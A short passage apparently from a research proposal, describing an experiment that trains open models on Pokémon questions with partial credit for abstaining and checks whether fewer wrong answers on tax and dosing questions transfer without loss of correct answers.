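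Testing the training claim requires a separate experiment on a few open models. One copy of each model would train on Pokémon items with Beam's rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A second copy would train on the same items with no credit for abstaining. The training would count as transferring if the first copy gave at least a quarter fewer wrong answers than the second on tax and dosing, while losing no more than 2 percentage points of right answers. A copy that had only learned to abstain more often on everything would probably lose more right answers than that.
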